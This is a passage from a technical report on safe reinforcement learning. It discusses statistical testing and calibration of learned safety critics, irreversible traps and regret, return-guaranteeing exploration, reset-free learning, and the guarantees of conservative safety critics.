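Uesato and colleagues then trained a network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. They tested the final agent mostly under those conditions and reweighted the results to correct for the selection. This cut the 510,000 episodes to 15,000 and the 11,000 to 750. The method relies on the final agent failing in ways that resemble its predecessors' failures. It also needs a long record of those failures, so it doesn't help with an agent that has only just started training.

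### Many states and actions

The numbers so far are for a single state-action pair. A floor of 20 by 20 tiles with four moves per tile has 1,600 pairs, so testing each one 299 times would take 478,400 trials. One episode can supply a trial for every pair it passes through, so the number of episodes may be much smaller. But if the robot reaches a given pair in only one episode out of 100, it needs about 29,900 episodes to collect 299 trials there. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever the policy changes.

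With many pairs, some dangerous ones will pass the test by luck. If all 1,600 had a risk of just over 0.01, about 80 of them would complete 299 trials without a failure. To have 95% confidence in all the limits at once, the tester can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the pairs, which raises the requirement to 1,033 trials per pair. That is only about three and a half times as many, so the large total number of trials is mostly due to the number of pairs.

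Adding up separate rule-of-three limits creates the opposite problem. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that this compounds their pessimism. Suppose a route has ten steps and the robot has taken each of them 299 times without falling. Each step has a limit of 1%, so the limits add up to about 10% for the whole route. But if the robot took those steps in 299 complete crossings, the tester can apply the rule to the whole route and get a limit of 1%.

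### Trials that are not independent

The Clopper-Pearson limit requires independent trials with the same failure probability, so GS and colleagues reset their simulator before every episode and draw the starting state and all random disturbances afresh. These conditions are harder to meet with a physical robot. *Physical AI* notes that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously.

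Suppose the floor is wet on one day in ten. The robot falls in half of its crossings on wet days and never falls on dry days, so its overall risk is 5% per crossing. If it makes 300 crossings on 300 randomly chosen days, it will almost certainly fall at least once. If it makes all 300 on one day, it has a 90% chance of not falling at all, and the rule of three would then wrongly put the risk below 1%. Training adds another source of dependence between episodes, because each new policy is learned from earlier episodes.

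The definition of failure also matters. GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure if the agent exceeds its safety budget or doesn't complete the task, because an agent can avoid all safety violations by ending every episode immediately.

### Networks that generalise

A neural safety critic doesn't need hundreds of trials for every state-action pair, because it can use data from similar states. Bootstrapping has a similar benefit, since the estimate for one tile draws on all the experience from the next, however the robot got there. But the rule of three then limits only the average risk, not the risk of an individual state. If the robot tries 300 tiles once each without falling, the average risk over those tiles is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Yet if one tile had a risk of 0.5 and the rest had none, the robot would still get through all 300 without falling half of the time.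 Whether the critic identifies that tile depends on how much it resembles the others, not just on the number of trials.

More data can make a critic worse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that, as violations become rare, the share of safe examples in the training data grows and the critic can forget kinds of failure it had already learned. The paper's method stores failures separately and keeps training on them, but this can distort the critic's probability estimates. If 1% of cases end in failure but half of the training examples are failures, a classifier that can't tell the cases apart will learn to output 0.5 instead of 0.01, unless the method corrects for the sampling.

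### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies of failure. To check it, a tester can record the critic's estimate once in each of 2,000 episodes, note how each episode ends, and group the episodes by predicted risk. The results might look like this:

| Predicted risk | Episodes | Failures expected | Failures observed | Observed frequency |
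|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 30 | 48 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 300 | 60 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 45 | 0.45 |

This critic underestimates small risks and overestimates large ones. The first row matters most for a filter because it contains the actions that almost any threshold would allow. Their true risk is about three times the prediction, but a tester needs enough data to detect this. With only 100 episodes in that row, the same failure rate would produce 3 failures where the critic predicted 1, and a perfectly calibrated critic would have an 8% chance of a result at least that bad.

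*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) reduces such a table to a single number, the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, weighted by the number of predictions in each group. In the example it is

$$0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.03 + 0.15 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 0.15 \approx 0.027.$$

The calibration error looks small only because most of the risks are small. A critic that gave every episode the overall failure rate of 0.0915 would have a calibration error of zero, but a filter couldn't use it to choose between actions. The Brier score, which *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* also reports, avoids this problem. It is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for failure, 0 for safety), so lower is better. The critic in the table scores 0.075, and the constant prediction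 would score 0.083.

These comparisons make sense only if the critic's output is meant as a probability. A discounted critic fails the check even if it has learned its target perfectly. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that many learned safety critics output substitute values that don't correspond to a probability of staying safe, which can make them inconsistent or too cautious. The check also needs a time horizon. If every step carries a 0.1% risk, the chance of failure is about 10% over 100 steps but nearly 100% over 10,000. With no time limit, every state would have a risk of 100%, and the metric couldn't distinguish between them.

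Tests of learned predictors have found the kind of error shown in the table. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) trained networks to predict from camera images whether a controlled system would stay safe. Before correction, the networks typically assigned too high a probability to whichever outcome they predicted. Adjusting these probabilities to match observed frequencies reduced the calibration error consistently, even for predictions many steps ahead.

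In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot tilted a bottle of rice and spilled some in 50 runs. The predicted failure probabilities for the actions that led to these spills didn't match the true risk. The researchers then used the spills to choose a new risk threshold, aiming to miss no more than 12% of dangerous cases. For a model that used only colour images, the threshold had to be 0.02, which implies that roughly one spill in eight had a predicted risk of about 2% or less. For a model that used several kinds of sensor input, it could be 0.24. The correction worked, but it required 50 real failures, which would be unacceptable with a helicopter.

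Accurate predictions also don't guarantee that the agent can prevent the failure. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) makes this point about agents built on language models. A second model predicted failures. When the predicted probability exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent, and the benefit of either intervention depends on what the agent does next.

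### Counting failures by phase of training

A calibration table for the final critic doesn't show how many failures occurred during training. Suppose two robots each fall 30 times in 3,000 episodes. The first falls 28 times in the first thousand episodes and once in each later thousand, while the second falls ten times in each thousand. Only the first has the early-training problem this report is about, and a test of the final policy alone would miss those 28 falls. Uesato and colleagues found that the reliability of their humanoid agents rose and fell during training, so the final policy isn't necessarily the safest.

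Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, divide training into thirds and propose a metric that also takes account of how long each violation lasts. For each episode $\tau$ in a batch $D$, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, $d_\tau^{\max}$, by the episode's length $l_\tau$. They take the highest value in the batch and average over batches:

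$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\right].$$

EMCC stands for expected maximum consecutive cost steps. Eckel and colleagues illustrate it with two paths near a forbidden zone. The paths have similar total costs, but one stays in the zone for 8 steps in a row and the other for at most 3. If both episodes lasted 50 steps, the values would be 0.16 (8/50) and 0.06 (3/50). They argue that short crossings do less harm and that the agent learns more from them about where the boundary lies.

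They tested several algorithms on a task in which the agent tries to get close to the centre of a circular forbidden zone. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the limit is 5 per episode. The table below gives the results on the hardest version for three algorithms: CPO, which Gao and colleagues also tested; WCSAC, which limits the average cost of the worst outcomes; and TRPO-Lag, which uses a cost penalty.

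| Algorithm | Cost per step in training | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Cost per episode after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 9.00 |

CPO and WCSAC had the same cost per step, but WCSAC's worst violations lasted much longer, especially later in training. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely, though its final policy exceeded the cost limit and WCSAC's had almost no cost. TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC of the three because it learned to take a short path through the forbidden zone. A low EMCC isn't enough to call an agent safe, and Eckel and colleagues recommend reading it alongside the cost curve.

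Cumulative cost is also misleading when episodes can end early. In a task with a hopping robot, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than another algorithm, SAC-LB, in the first third of training, but its episodes were much shorter. Its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76. These are averages over only three runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

In most of the tasks, EMCC decreased during training for the algorithms that learn only from fresh data, which fits the view that exploration is most dangerous at the start. But the metric is suited to tasks where an agent can take many unsafe steps in one episode. If the first failure ends the episode, the longest unsafe run is always one step, and EMCC mostly reflects episode length. For the robot and the pit, the number of falls in each phase is more informative.

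### Disagreement between critics

The checks above need failures, or at least many completed episodes. Disagreement within an ensemble of critics can give a warning before any failure occurs. Wu and colleagues use it as a sign of scarce data.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* describes a safety policy that was first trained in simulation, where episodes could start from any state, for 2 million steps on a cart that balances a pole and 2.5 million on a drone. Five critics estimated how many steps this policy would need to return to a safe region, and five others estimated how close it would come to failure on the way. Each critic predicted a range of outcomes, and the agent used the worst 10%. The safety policy and its critics then stayed fixed while a second policy learned to reach goals. On the cart, the safety policy took over when the estimated time to safety exceeded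 70 steps and gave back control when it fell below 30. It also took over when the predicted path came too close to failure.

The researchers trained four safety policies for the cart and used each in three runs. The number of mistakes per run ranged from 0 to 27. On the drone, they used three safety policies across nine runs, and no run had more than 7 mistakes.

Each run on the cart lasted 500,000 steps and each episode at most 500, so the best safety policy completed at least 3,000 episodes without a mistake. By the rule of three, its risk was below about 0.1% per episode, though this figure is rough because the goal-reaching policy kept changing. For someone about to train a new safety policy, however, the relevant sample is the four policies, whose results varied widely.

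In the failed episode that the researchers present as typical, the critics disagreed strongly before the mistake, and their disagreement rose and fell as control passed between the two policies. The researchers take this as evidence of the gaps mentioned earlier in the safety policy's training. The agent did not use the disagreement to decide when to switch policies, but the researchers suggest doing so as an improvement. One episode can't show how well that would work, because the critics may also disagree in many episodes where nothing goes wrong.

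Agreement among the critics is also weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all give the same low risk estimate for the edge of the pit before the first fall.

### The outcomes of rejected actions

When the filter rejects an action, nobody observes what the action would have caused. With a threshold of 0.15, the last two rows of the calibration table would be empty, and the tester couldn't discover that the critic overestimates large risks. Failure counts have the same limit because they cover only actions the agent took. Even strong agreement between critics doesn't confirm that a rejected action was dangerous. Overestimates can also persist during training because the filter blocks the actions whose outcomes could correct them.

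In the cart experiment, no run had a single mistake when both thresholds were 30 steps, but the agent reached few of its goals. With thresholds of 70 and 30 steps, it reached about 70%, while an ordinary agent without a safety policy reached about 98%. Some of the missed goals were close to the edge of the permitted area, and the safety policy kept the cart away from them. The ordinary agent's success suggests that many of these goals could be reached without failure, but no one could have learned this from the safe agent's records alone.

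The same limit applies formally to Uesato and colleagues' reweighting method, whose estimate is unbiased only if the tester sometimes samples every condition that can lead to failure. A filter that always rejects an action breaks this requirement. In a simulator, the tester can copy the state and try the rejected action there. On a real robot, the filter could let through a random 1% of the actions it would normally reject, and the tester could give each outcome 100 times the weight. But the robot would have to propose a given action about 29,900 times to collect 299 trials of it, and any failures in those trials would happen on the physical robot.

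## Why do early errors matter most where there is no way back?

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends outside the pit, and it falls in on step 10. If someone puts it back on a starting tile every 100 steps, it loses 90 steps of reward and adds one labelled failure to its records. If nobody ever resets it and it was meant to run for a million steps, it loses 999,990 steps of reward. The fall still raises the risk estimate for the last tile before the pit, but the robot learns nothing further and never gets to use the new estimate.

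### Regret

Theorists measure the cost of learning by regret, the reward an agent loses by not having followed the best policy from the start. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines the regret of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ after $m$ steps as

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \sup_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big].$$

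Regret is sublinear if the average loss per step, $R_m/m$, tends to zero. An agent can keep making mistakes and still have sublinear regret. If it picks an action worth 0 instead of one worth 1 on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its regret is 10 after a thousand steps and only 20 after a million. Leike calls a class of problems learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret on every problem in the class.

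### Two worlds that look the same

Traps make the general problem unlearnable. The standard proof uses a pair of environments that Marcus Hutter published in 2005 and Leike restates. In both, an agent faces two doors and cannot come back through either. One door leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other leads to a trap, where the reward is always 0. The trap is behind the left door in one environment and the right door in the other.

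Before its first move the agent has seen nothing that differs between the two worlds, so any learning algorithm has to treat them alike. An algorithm that goes left in one also goes left in the other. Its regret after $m$ steps is then:

| First move | Regret if the trap is on the left | Regret if the trap is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | $m$ | 0 |
| Right | 0 | $m$ |

Choosing at random doesn't help. If the agent goes left with probability $q$, its expected regret is $qm$ in one world and $(1-q)m$ in the other. These add up to $m$, so at least one is $m/2$ or more. The agent learns which world it is in from its first move, but by then it has no decision left to make.

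The same reasoning applies to a learned risk metric. Before the first move, a safety critic gives the left door the same estimated risk in both worlds, although the true risk is 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. The estimate is therefore off by at least 0.5 in at least one of them. A better network or a faster update rule can't reduce this error because the critic has no data yet to learn from.

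Refusing to choose doesn't give sublinear regret either. If the agent can also stay where it is for a reward of 0.5 per step, it can avoid the trap by staying, but its regret is then $m/2$ in both worlds. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain that the agent can't neglect an unexplored action because it could lead to paradise, but can't risk it either because it could lead to disaster.

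An agent therefore needs something besides its own trial and error. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that it needs prior knowledge, which people can either write down formally or pass on by taking part in the learning. Plaut and colleagues group existing work by whether it assumes all errors are recoverable (through resets, for example), gives the agent prior knowledge, or gives it outside help. Both papers prove sublinear regret for agents that can ask for help.

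The argument applies only if the two worlds look identical until it is too late. If the robot can see the pit from a safe distance, or feel a draught from under one of the doors, the worlds differ before the choice and the proof no longer applies. It is also a worst-case result. An agent that correctly believes there is a 99% chance that the trap is on the left can go right and expect to lose only 1% of the possible reward. Its expected regret still grows linearly, at $0.01m$, but many designers would accept that. An agent that cares only about avoiding disaster, and knows one safe action, can keep repeating that action.

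### Assumptions that remove the problem

Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always return to any state it has left. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls an environment ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other, and notes that this rarely holds in practice. A crashed helicopter, for example, can't recover on its own. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) calls the same property "communicating", while Leike uses "ergodic" for a stronger condition, in which the agent returns to its starting state whatever policy it follows.

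Regret guarantees under these assumptions often depend on the diameter of the environment, which is roughly the number of steps needed to get from one state to another in the worst case. One bound that Leike cites grows in proportion to the diameter. A pit with no exit makes the diameter infinite, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Recoverability is a condition on rewards instead of states. Leike compares an agent that always follows the best policy with one that follows the worst policy for $t-1$ steps and then switches to the best. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the value each agent can still obtain tends to zero as $t$ grows. Whether it does depends on how far ahead the agents look. If climbing out of a ditch takes 50 steps without reward, an agent that counts the next 100 steps equally loses half their value, while one that counts the next 10,000 loses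 0.5%. Leike therefore requires the planning horizon to grow over time. With an ordinary fixed discount, even an environment without traps may not be recoverable.

Dai uses a simpler definition, calling an environment recoverable if the best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every state. Mixing cream into coffee is irreversible but harmless if the drinker wanted it. Breaking a glass, however, does lasting harm if the agent has only glue to repair it.

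Episodic resets also remove the problem. If someone returns the agent to the two doors every 100 steps, a wrong first choice adds at most 100 to the agent's regret. The agent then knows which door to use, so its total regret never exceeds 100, however many episodes follow.

Some papers keep the trap but change the definition of regret. Kosoy describes a version that compares each episode with the best policy from the agent's current state, taking its earlier behaviour as given. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in the trap does perfectly by this standard, because no action there is better than any other. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for sublinear regret of this kind in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Suppose the robot makes a random move 1% of the time, and one of its four moves from a certain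 tile leads into the pit. Exploration alone then gives it a 0.25% chance of falling on each visit to that tile, and a 92% chance of falling within 1,000 visits.

### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel don't assume that the agent can always return. They require it to choose policies that probably preserve its ability to return. The agent starts at a home state $s_0$ with a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. It explores with an outbound policy $\pi_o$ until a random recall time $T$, and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if

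$$\exists\, \pi_r: \quad \mathbb{E}_\beta\, \mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}\big[B_{s_0}\big]\Big] \ge \delta,$$

where $P$ stands for the uncertain transition probabilities, $S_T$ is the agent's state when the recall comes, and $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it doesn't. With $\delta = 0.98$, the agent must be at least 98% sure of getting home under its own belief.

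The definition applies to policies because Moldovan and Abbeel found that labelling individual states and actions as safe or unsafe isn't enough. The same action can belong to a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending on how often the agent repeats it. The definition also requires a single return policy, because the existence of a way home doesn't make it safe to go in if there are two exits and the agent doesn't know which leads home.

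Averaging over the uncertainty is also dangerous. Suppose a gate behind the robot either always opens or never opens, with equal probability. In the average model, the gate opens on half of all attempts, so the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99.9%. In reality, the robot has a 50% chance of being stuck however often it tries.

Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. This makes their method overly cautious. In one of their grid worlds, a move had a 20% chance of leaving no way back, but the method treated the chance as 40%.

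They also simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of at most 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. The table shows how much each setting reduced the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
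| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average model with a required safety level of 0.98 learned just as little. Caution therefore improved exploration here, although the rover learned most when the setting allowed a 30% chance of never returning. Requiring certainty of return made exploration impossible.

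To do this, the rover relied on satellite measurements of the terrain, knowledge of which slopes it could climb, and the ability to measure heights from a distance. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that an agent must be able to learn about an action before trying it. The method would not help a robot that could discover a cliff only by driving over it. The 98% chance of return is also calculated from the rover's beliefs about the terrain, so if its map is wrong, the real chance could be much lower. Dai objects that such detailed knowledge of all possible environments conflicts with the ignorance that learning is supposed to start from, and that avoiding every action that is risky in any of them is too conservative.

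*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) keeps the return requirement but applies it to a growing set of states. The agent visits a new state only if it predicts that the state is safe and that it can return from there to the states it has already classified as safe.

### Lost before the crash

An agent can enter an irrecoverable state, one where no action can prevent a failure, before anything visibly goes wrong. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, give the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb. It hasn't hit anything, but no amount of braking will stop it in time.

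With a braking deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs 31 metres and 2.8 seconds to stop. On a slippery road with half the grip, it needs 62 metres. A risk metric that detects only the collision is still low when the car is 20 metres from the curb, where every available action already leads to a crash. By the time the metric rises, neither a safety filter nor a backup policy can prevent the crash.

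Designers can't easily label irrecoverable states in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) let the engineer specify which states are violations, but not which are irrecoverable, because that would require knowing how the system moves. For the car, the engineer can mark the curb, but the 31 metres depend on the brakes, the tyres and the road.

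An untrained critic therefore has to learn the boundary from crashes. At ten decisions per second, a car that brakes slightly too late spends 28 steps in irrecoverable states. If the car repeated the same path and learned as the robot did in the five-tile corridor, the estimate at the boundary would stay at zero until the 28th crash.

Even after training, a critic with a discount of 0.9 gives a certain crash 28 steps away a value of only 0.05. Thomas and colleagues calculate how large a penalty has to be to compensate for discounting. They treat an unsafe state as one where the agent receives $-C$ on every later step, and assume that any irrecoverable state leads to failure within $H^*$ steps. The best policy then always prefers safe actions if

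$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, the penalty must exceed 0.7 if failure follows within 5 steps, and 18 if failure can take 28 steps. Sue and colleagues instead increase the penalty the later failure occurs in the episode, which cancels the discounting. With correct values, safe states then score above zero and irrecoverable ones below. Both results apply to fully learned values, so neither makes the early estimates more accurate. Sue and colleagues accept that the learned boundary may not lie at zero and suggest a higher threshold as a margin.

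Whether a state is recoverable in practice also depends on the backup policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) counts a state as recoverable if the backup policy can bring the system back to a known safe region within a fixed time with high probability. Fewer states are recoverable when the backup policy is poorly trained.

### Counting resets

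Resetting a simulator is easy, but resetting a physical robot usually requires a person to watch and step in. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (Nguyen and Cheng, 2023) gives the example of a robot arm that knocks a block off the table while learning to stack. The arm can't reach the block, so someone has to put it back. Reset-free learning still permits such interventions, but it penalizes each one to keep the total low.

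One approach is to train a second policy that returns the agent to its starting position. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), the agent also abandons an attempt early if it seems to be heading for a state it can't return from. A person then has to reset the agent less often, but still sometimes, because an imperfect reset policy can miss a dangerous state early in training. The person steps in once the reset policy has failed a set number of times. Allowing more failures avoids unnecessary interventions, but an agent that is stuck then stays stuck for longer without learning anything.

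*When to Ask for Help* (2022) assigns a reward lower than any ordinary reward to actions that lead to irreversible states. It uses binary search to find where a recorded path became irreversible, so a path of 1,000 steps needs only about ten labels. The agent still has to enter some irreversible states before there are any to label.

Dai treats a reset as an ordinary action that takes the agent to its initial state for no reward, and judges algorithms by their regret and number of resets. The target is a policy that achieves the highest long-run reward without resetting. In a small simulation, an algorithm given the effect of the reset action in advance collected more reward and reset less often than the standard version, which had to learn it. These results, which Dai calls preliminary, come from typical runs with a shared random seed.

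Nguyen and Cheng prove that regret and the number of resets can both be sublinear. For environments that $d$ features describe linearly, with $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, both grow at most like $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the number of resets grew like $\sqrt{K}$, half of them would happen in the first quarter of training. But the bound is too loose to be of much use for that period. An episode can contain at most one reset, so the bound is only informative once it is smaller than the number of episodes. With 10 features and 100 steps per episode, that takes about $10^{11}$ episodes.

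The proof also assumes that some policy can avoid a reset from the starting state of every episode. Assuming this only for the first episode isn't enough, because a mistake there could lead to a reset into a state where every action causes another reset. The total number of resets would then grow linearly.

Most experiments with risk metrics don't measure what an agent loses when it can't recover from an early error. In the four simulated tasks of Thomas and colleagues, a violation ends the episode and the agent starts again. They report total violations, which is useful, but without resets only the first would matter. Suppose one agent falls 30 times in 3,000 episodes, first in episode 2, and another falls 60 times, first in episode 900. The first agent has the better total, but without resets it would have completed one episode and the other 899. Benchmarks also tend to include a signal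 that the agent has failed. Dai notes that in the widely used Gym environments the agent receives a signal when it reaches a terminal state, whereas an agent in a larger trap has to work out for itself that it is stuck.

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested learning with resets about a thousand times rarer than usual. Methods designed for this setting did substantially worse than ordinary learning with frequent resets, and they made no progress on two of the robot-arm tasks. The comparison measured task success, not safety. Frequent resets also give an agent more practice from useful starting positions, so traps may not explain the whole gap. Even so, results with frequent resets are a poor guide to how a method will learn without them.

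### When failures are acceptable

Some early failures are acceptable. Dai argues that a ban on mistakes during learning misrepresents how engineers develop controllers. They routinely replace worn parts and clear the workspace, and in a simulator they can pause a run or start another copy. If recovering from a fall takes only a few minutes and a cheap part, a hundred falls may be worth accepting for an accurate risk estimate, and they provide evidence that caution cannot provide. Dai thinks the strict approach of Moldovan and Abbeel suits only errors that engineers cannot recover from even during training.

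Kosoy gives spacecraft, surgery and rescue work as cases where fatal mistakes in training are unacceptable, unless a simulation can capture all the relevant details of the physical world, so that the agent can make those mistakes in the simulation. Plaut and colleagues doubt that training in simulation is enough for very general agents, which they expect to meet unfamiliar situations after deployment however carefully their developers trained them. The agent's risk estimates for those situations would again be untested, and unlike in a simulation, it might be impossible to reset after a mistake.

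## Can the agent be cautious until it has data?

If an agent can't undo a failure, its untested risk estimates should be too high rather than too low. The simplest way to do this is to start every estimate at 1 instead of 0. Suppose the five one-way tiles from the earlier example lead to the charger instead of the pit, so their true risk is 0. The charger's estimate is fixed at 0, and the robot again learns at a rate of 0.5. Low estimates now spread back from the charger as slowly as high estimates spread back from the pit. After five trips, the estimate at the entrance is still about 0.97. It would take thirteen trips to bring it below a threshold of 0.15, but a filter with that threshold blocks the robot from making the first trip.

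This kind of caution keeps the robot away from both unknown pits and unknown chargers, so researchers have tried more selective versions that raise the estimated risk of some actions more than others.

### A critic that overestimates

Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted their conservative safety critic from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from a fixed set of records. That method deliberately underestimates the reward of actions the records don't cover, so that a lucky overestimate can't attract the agent to them. For a safety critic, the cautious error is in the other direction, so they reverse the sign. At each update, the critic minimises

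$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $D$ is the store of recorded steps, $\pi$ is the current policy and $y$ is the usual bootstrapped target. The last term is the training error of an ordinary critic. The first term raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose in the recorded states, and the second lowers the estimates for the actions the agent actually took there. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of both.

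If the critic is a table and the targets don't change, the minimum is easy to calculate. With $\beta(a \mid s)$ as the share of visits to $s$ in which the agent took action $a$, it is

$$Q_C(s,a) = y(s,a) + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

The critic's risk estimate for an action increases with how often the current policy chooses it relative to how often it appears in the records. On a tile beside the pit, for example, the robot might have stepped back on 80% of its recorded visits and walked along the edge on 20%, while its current policy chooses each with equal probability. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, the estimate for walking along the edge rises by 0.75 and the estimate for stepping back falls by 0.19. The critic therefore overestimates risk by 0.28 when averaged over the policy's choices, but underestimates the risk of stepping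 back, the more familiar action. A filter that favours low estimates will tend to pick these underestimated actions.

The estimated risk increases most for an action that the policy might choose but has never tried. It rises until it reaches 1, where Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap it. The increase is the same whether the untried action leads to the pit or to the charger.

In the first batch of episodes, the penalty is mostly unrelated to danger. The filter executes the actions that the untrained critic rates least risky, so the records contain mostly those actions. By the formula above, the first update then lowers their risk estimates further and raises the others. This reinforces an arbitrary preference until one of the preferred actions leads to a failure.

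### The changing threshold

The filter's threshold depends on how often the agent failed in the previous batch:

$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\big(\chi - \hat V_C\big).$$

Here $\chi$ is the failure probability the designer permits per episode, and $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate in the last batch. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\chi = 0.03$, as in most of the experiments, the threshold is 0.0003 after a batch without failures and 0.0002 after a batch with a 1% failure rate. It reaches zero at a 3% failure rate and is negative above that, so no probability can be below it.

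The first threshold is zero because the algorithm starts by assuming that the failure rate equals $\chi$. The filter therefore falls back on the action with the lowest of its 100 estimates, as it does after any later batch with too many failures. In a batch of twenty episodes, one failure makes the rate 5%, so the next threshold is negative. Early in training, when failures are most common, the filter can thus rank actions but cannot reject all of them.

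The critic also influences the policy. During policy training, a Lagrange multiplier penalises actions with high estimated risk, so the policy should gradually propose fewer dangerous actions. This also depends on the critic's accuracy.

### What the bound requires

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a limit on the failure probability of each new policy. With probability at least $1-\omega$,

$$V_C^{\text{new}} \;\le\; \chi + \zeta - M + K, \qquad \zeta \le \frac{C'\sqrt{\log(1/\omega)}}{N},$$

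where $C'$ is a constant and the table below explains the other terms. Two of them use the advantage of an action, which here means how much riskier the action is than the policy's average choice in the same state.

| Term | Meaning | Early in training |
|---|---|---|
| $\chi$ | Permitted failure probability | Fixed by the designer |
| $\zeta$ | Error in the measured failure rate of the old policy, from $N$ samples | Largest, because $N$ is small |
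| $M = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$ | Margin that lowers the bound, where $\Delta$ is the average overestimate of the advantage | Uncertain, because the critic has barely learned |
| $K = \gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}\,/(1-\gamma)^2$ | Allowance for the change in policy, where $\delta$ limits the size of the change and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average advantage in any state | Up to about 2,800 with the published settings |

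The last figure follows from $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_C = 2$, the worst case the proof allows. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is meaningless unless the overestimate $\Delta$ cancels this term. To bring the bound down to $\chi$, $\Delta$ would have to be at least 28. But if all estimates lie between 0 and 1, an advantage lies between −1 and 1, so $\Delta$ can't exceed 2. The true $\epsilon_C$ may be far below its worst case. If it were 0.01, an overestimate of 0.14 would be enough. However, the agent can't check this in advance, because $\epsilon_C$ depends on the policy that the update will produce.

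According to the proof, a sufficiently large $\alpha$ will produce the necessary overestimate. The required $\alpha$ grows as successive policies become more alike, because the first two terms of the loss then nearly cancel. Limiting the change in policy therefore shrinks the allowance in the bound but also weakens the overestimate. If $\alpha$ is very large, the estimated risk of every action exceeds the threshold and the agent never moves. The algorithm avoids this by stopping after 100 candidate actions and taking the one with the lowest estimated risk. But the first step of the proof assumes that every executed action is below the threshold, so the guarantee doesn't apply when the algorithm uses this fallback. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, when the critic is inaccurate, and say that it holds for most of training.

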